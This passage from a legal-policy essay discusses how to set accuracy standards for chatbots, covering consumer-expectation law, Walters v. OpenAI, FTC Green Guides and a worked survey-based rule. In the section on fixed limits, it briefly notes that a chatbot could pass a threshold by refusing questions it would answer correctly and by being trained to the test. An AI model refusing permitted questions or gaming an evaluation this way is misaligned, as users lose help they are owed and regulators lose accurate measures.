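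The evidence for the first test is usually the jurors' own experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver had badly injured her ankles when the floor of her Camaro buckled in a crash. The same court said that jurors should rely on consumer expectations only when everyday experience tells them how safe a product ought to be. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's wheel and floor should behave in a particular collision, so the trial judge should have told the jury to weigh risks against benefits instead. The court still upheld the driver's award because the mistaken instruction had probably made no difference.

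The court also said that experts can't testify about what ordinary consumers expect when jurors already have that knowledge. Experts normally present surveys to juries, so this version of an expectation standard leaves little room for survey evidence.

A chatbot's accuracy on drug doses looks more like the Camaro's floor than like an everyday matter. Millions of people use chatbots, but the experiments suggest they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects. A survey would still produce a number, but many respondents might be guessing. The test also mainly covers injuries and damage to property. It might apply to an injury from a wrong dose, if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, but it would do little for someone who lost a tax refund because of a chatbot's error.

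### What one reader of ChatGPT believed

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a chatbot's statement to a single reader, the journalist Frederick Riehl. In 2023 Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

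Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably take the statement to describe actual facts. The judge asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have concluded, and the evidence was about what Riehl knew. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) notes that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than ChatGPT's information, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

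The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She held that such a reader could not have taken the reply as fact, and that Walters had failed to prove fault or recoverable damages. Each reason was enough by itself, so a survey of ordinary users would not have saved his case. It would also have measured the beliefs of users in general, whereas ChatGPT had made the accusation only to Riehl.

The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that nobody can reasonably believe a chatbot. A reader who had never heard of the lawsuit would have had less reason to doubt the answer. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, emphasized the company's efforts to warn users, but most experiments have found that general warnings do little to change what people believe. A court that wants to know whether ordinary users believed an answer shouldn't treat a notice on the screen as proof that they didn't.

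### Five errors expected, twelve found

Suppose a survey finds that users expect 5 wrong answers in 100 on a certain kind of tax question, and testing finds that the chatbot gives 12. The company could improve the chatbot, correct users' belief, or stop making the claim that encourages it.

The effects depend on how users decide what to check. Take a bookkeeper who asks 100 of these questions. A check takes her five minutes and always catches an error, and each error she misses costs her an hour. If she expects 5 errors in 100, skipping a check seems to cost an average of three minutes, so she never checks. The real cost is 7.2 minutes. Suppose also that the company's claim accounts for only two points of her mistake, and that the rest comes from using the chatbot:

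| Response | Actual errors in 100 | Errors she expects | Does she check? | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | No | 720 minutes |
| Improve the product | 5 | 5 | No | 300 minutes |
| Correct the belief | 12 | 12 | Yes | 500 minutes |
| Restrict the claim | 12 | 7 | No | 720 minutes |

Improving the product helps her most, but the company may not know how. If it can only reduce the errors to 8, and tells her so, her best choice will still be not to check, and she will lose 480 minutes.

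Correcting her belief saves 220 minutes without any change to the model. But the company has to find a message that changes her estimate, and "AI can make mistakes" probably won't.

Restricting the claim doesn't help her in this example, because an estimate of 7 errors is still too low to make her check. It would help people who know the chatbot only from advertising more. It also stops the company from winning customers with a promise it can't keep, which is a good reason to require the restriction even when current users gain nothing.

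A rule against deception would normally let the company choose among these responses. Many companies would change the sentence on their website, because that is much cheaper than removing seven errors in 100.

### What people expect and what they are owed

The most serious objection to using measured expectations as a standard is that a survey of what people believe can't establish what a company owes them. If users expect a chatbot to get 30 out of 100 drug doses wrong and it gets 25 wrong, it meets their expectations but is still dangerous. If they expect perfect arithmetic, a chatbot that makes one error in 10,000 sums falls short of the standard.

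When the FTC revised the Green Guides, a certification company and a clothing trade group raised a version of this objection, arguing that the agency shouldn't base its advice on consumers' mistakes. The FTC replied that the legal test is whether a claim misleads reasonable consumers, and that a claim can satisfy a scientific definition and still mislead them.

Measured expectations are a good basis for a rule about advertising, but not for a rule about how accurate a chatbot must be. The FTC didn't try to use them that way in its Green Guides, which set no standards for environmental performance. For a similar reason, California has a second test for product design, which lets a jury find a product defective even if it was as safe as people expected.

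### Lowering people's hopes

A company could also try to meet an expectation standard by telling people to expect very little. Product law has long had this problem. Under a pure expectations test, a manufacturer may escape liability for a machine that obviously lacks a safety guard, because the danger is no worse than buyers expect.

The standard can prevent the easiest version of this by measuring what users believe, not whether the company displayed a notice. A company would get no credit for small print that leaves users expecting 5 errors. If a message raises their estimate to 12, they are better off, as the bookkeeper was.

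But a cautious company might exaggerate its error rate. If it persuades her to expect 30 errors in 100, she will check any answer where a mistake would lose her more than about 17 minutes. When a mistake would lose her 20 minutes, she will spend five minutes checking to avoid an average loss of 2.4 minutes. The rule should therefore require an accurate figure, not just one that avoids overstating reliability. It should also apply to every company, since a company that admits to 12 errors may otherwise lose customers to a rival that makes 15 and doesn't disclose them.

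### The people an average hides

Suppose a chatbot makes 12 errors, and 70 of its 100 users expect 15 while the other 30 expect 5. The average expectation is 12, so the chatbot would pass a test based on averages, even though 30 users expect fewer than half the real number of errors.

A standard can instead limit the share of users who are badly wrong. But some people will give a low number whatever the company does, because they misread the question or answer carelessly. To estimate how many, a researcher could tell a separate group that the chatbot makes 12 errors in 100 and then ask them the same question. If 9% of this group still say six or fewer, the company shouldn't have to get below 9%.

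### Results that expire

Chatbots change much faster than the FTC revises its Green Guides. The agency says it can't commit to a full review more than once every ten years, though it can revisit parts sooner. The FTC (2022) still listed 2012 as the date of the last revision.

This is a strong objection to any rule that writes a survey result into permanent regulations. The Green Guides partly avoid it by letting a company rely on newer evidence about its customers. A chatbot standard could go further and make the company responsible for keeping the evidence current. The FTC would struggle to keep it current alone, because federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they survey the public. The FTC had to file its *Supporting Statement for a Paperwork Reduction Act Submission to OMB* (2014) to get that approval for a second study of green claims.

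Accuracy measurements also go out of date faster than belief surveys. A new model can change the error rate overnight, but people probably take weeks or months to notice. A company could test accuracy before every release and survey beliefs once a year.

### Fixed limits and published error rates

A regulator could avoid surveys by setting a fixed limit, such as no more than 2 wrong drug doses in 100. This would protect people who expect little, and the company would know in advance what it has to achieve.

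Someone has to choose the limit, though, and a strict one could remove a chatbot that is more accurate than whatever its users would turn to instead. A company can also pass the test by making its chatbot refuse more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. And once a company has to pass a test to sell its product, it has a strong incentive to train its model for that test.

A regulator could instead require companies to publish error rates by task. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed asked for this kind of information, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide how many errors are too many. But publishing a rate may improve people's estimates without changing what they do, as happened in one of the feedback experiments. Companies could also choose questions their chatbots do well on, so an outside body would need to write or at least approve the test.

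These approaches work better together than alone. An expectation standard compares people's beliefs with a measured error rate, so publishing that rate takes little extra work. Fixed limits make most sense for a few tasks where an error can injure someone who has no way to check the answer. For other tasks, a regulator could let companies sell chatbots of different quality as long as customers know roughly how reliable each one is.

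### What a workable standard would have to specify

A rule that says only that chatbots must meet "reasonable expectations of accuracy" would leave a company unable to tell whether it complied. For the tax example, a usable rule might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Questions about federal filing deadlines for individuals, drawn from a list that the company hasn't seen |
| Population | Adults who used the chatbot for tax questions in the past three months, plus possible customers who have just seen its home page |
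| Error measure | Answers with at least one factual error that could change what the user does, with refusals reported separately |
| Threshold | The share expecting half the real number of errors or fewer is no more than 10 points above the share in a group told the real number |
| Retest date | Accuracy before each new model replaces the old one, and beliefs every year |

Suppose 34% of 400 users expect six errors or fewer, compared with 9% of 400 people who were told the real number. The difference is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 30, so the company fails the standard. It would then have to improve the chatbot, correct the belief or stop promoting the chatbot for this task.

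The 10-point threshold is a policy choice. It is near the bottom of the range that courts and the FTC have accepted in advertising cases, and a regulator might set it higher for recipes and lower for drug doses.

The survey has to cover the people the rule is meant to protect. Tesla was right that owners and other drivers may understand a name differently, but owners aren't the only group that matters. A rule to protect people deciding whether to subscribe has to include people who haven't subscribed yet, while current users matter more if the goal is to prevent errors in use. Each group should have to pass separately, because a combined average would let accurate answers from well-informed users obscure the mistaken beliefs of misled customers.

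The accuracy test also needs enough questions. If the chatbot gets 24 of 200 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5%, so half that rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 8 errors in 100. The company and the regulator could then argue over which users count as misled. With 1,000 questions and the same error rate, the range narrows to between 10% and 14%.

Asking users how many errors they expect also makes it easier to apply the standard to new models, because the regulator can reuse last year's answers. If a new version makes 8 errors instead of 12, the regulator can count the users who expected 4 or fewer as misled. If it makes 20, the cutoff rises to 10 and more of the same users count as misled.
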